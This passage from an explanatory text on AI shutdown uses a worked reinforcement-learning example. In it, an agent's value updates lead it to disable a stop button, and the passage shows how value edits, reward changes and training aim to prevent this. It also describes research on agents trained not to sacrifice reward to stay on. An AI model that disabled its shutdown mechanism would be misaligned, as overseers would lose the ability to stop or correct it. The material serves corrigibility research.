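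The new entry fails the Bellman check because the reward still implies a value of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. If the agent keeps updating its values, the entry rises to 5.5, 5.95, 6.36 and 6.72. After the fourth update, the agent estimates that disabling the button is worth 5.44, so it disables the button. To make the lower value last, the designer has to stop the updates or change the reward as well. A reward of 0.5 per step after tampering would work, since 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.

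A change to the reward lasts, but it may come too late, because an agent that learns from experience discovers the penalty only after it has disabled the button. This is a reason to shape the agent's learned values before it can disable the button, for example by training it on many harmless situations where someone asks it to stop.

Direct changes can also have unexpected side effects, as happened with the feature for the g2 pawn in the chess network that Lin and colleagues studied.

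Many language models have no separate table of values to edit, so developers usually change their preferences through more training, which again requires a reward. The reward doesn't have to describe the preferences the developers want. Cullen and colleagues reward agents for collecting coins and for varying the length of their histories, in the hope of getting agents that won't give anything up to stay switched on. They have to test what the agents do to find out whether this worked, because they can't tell from the reward rule alone.
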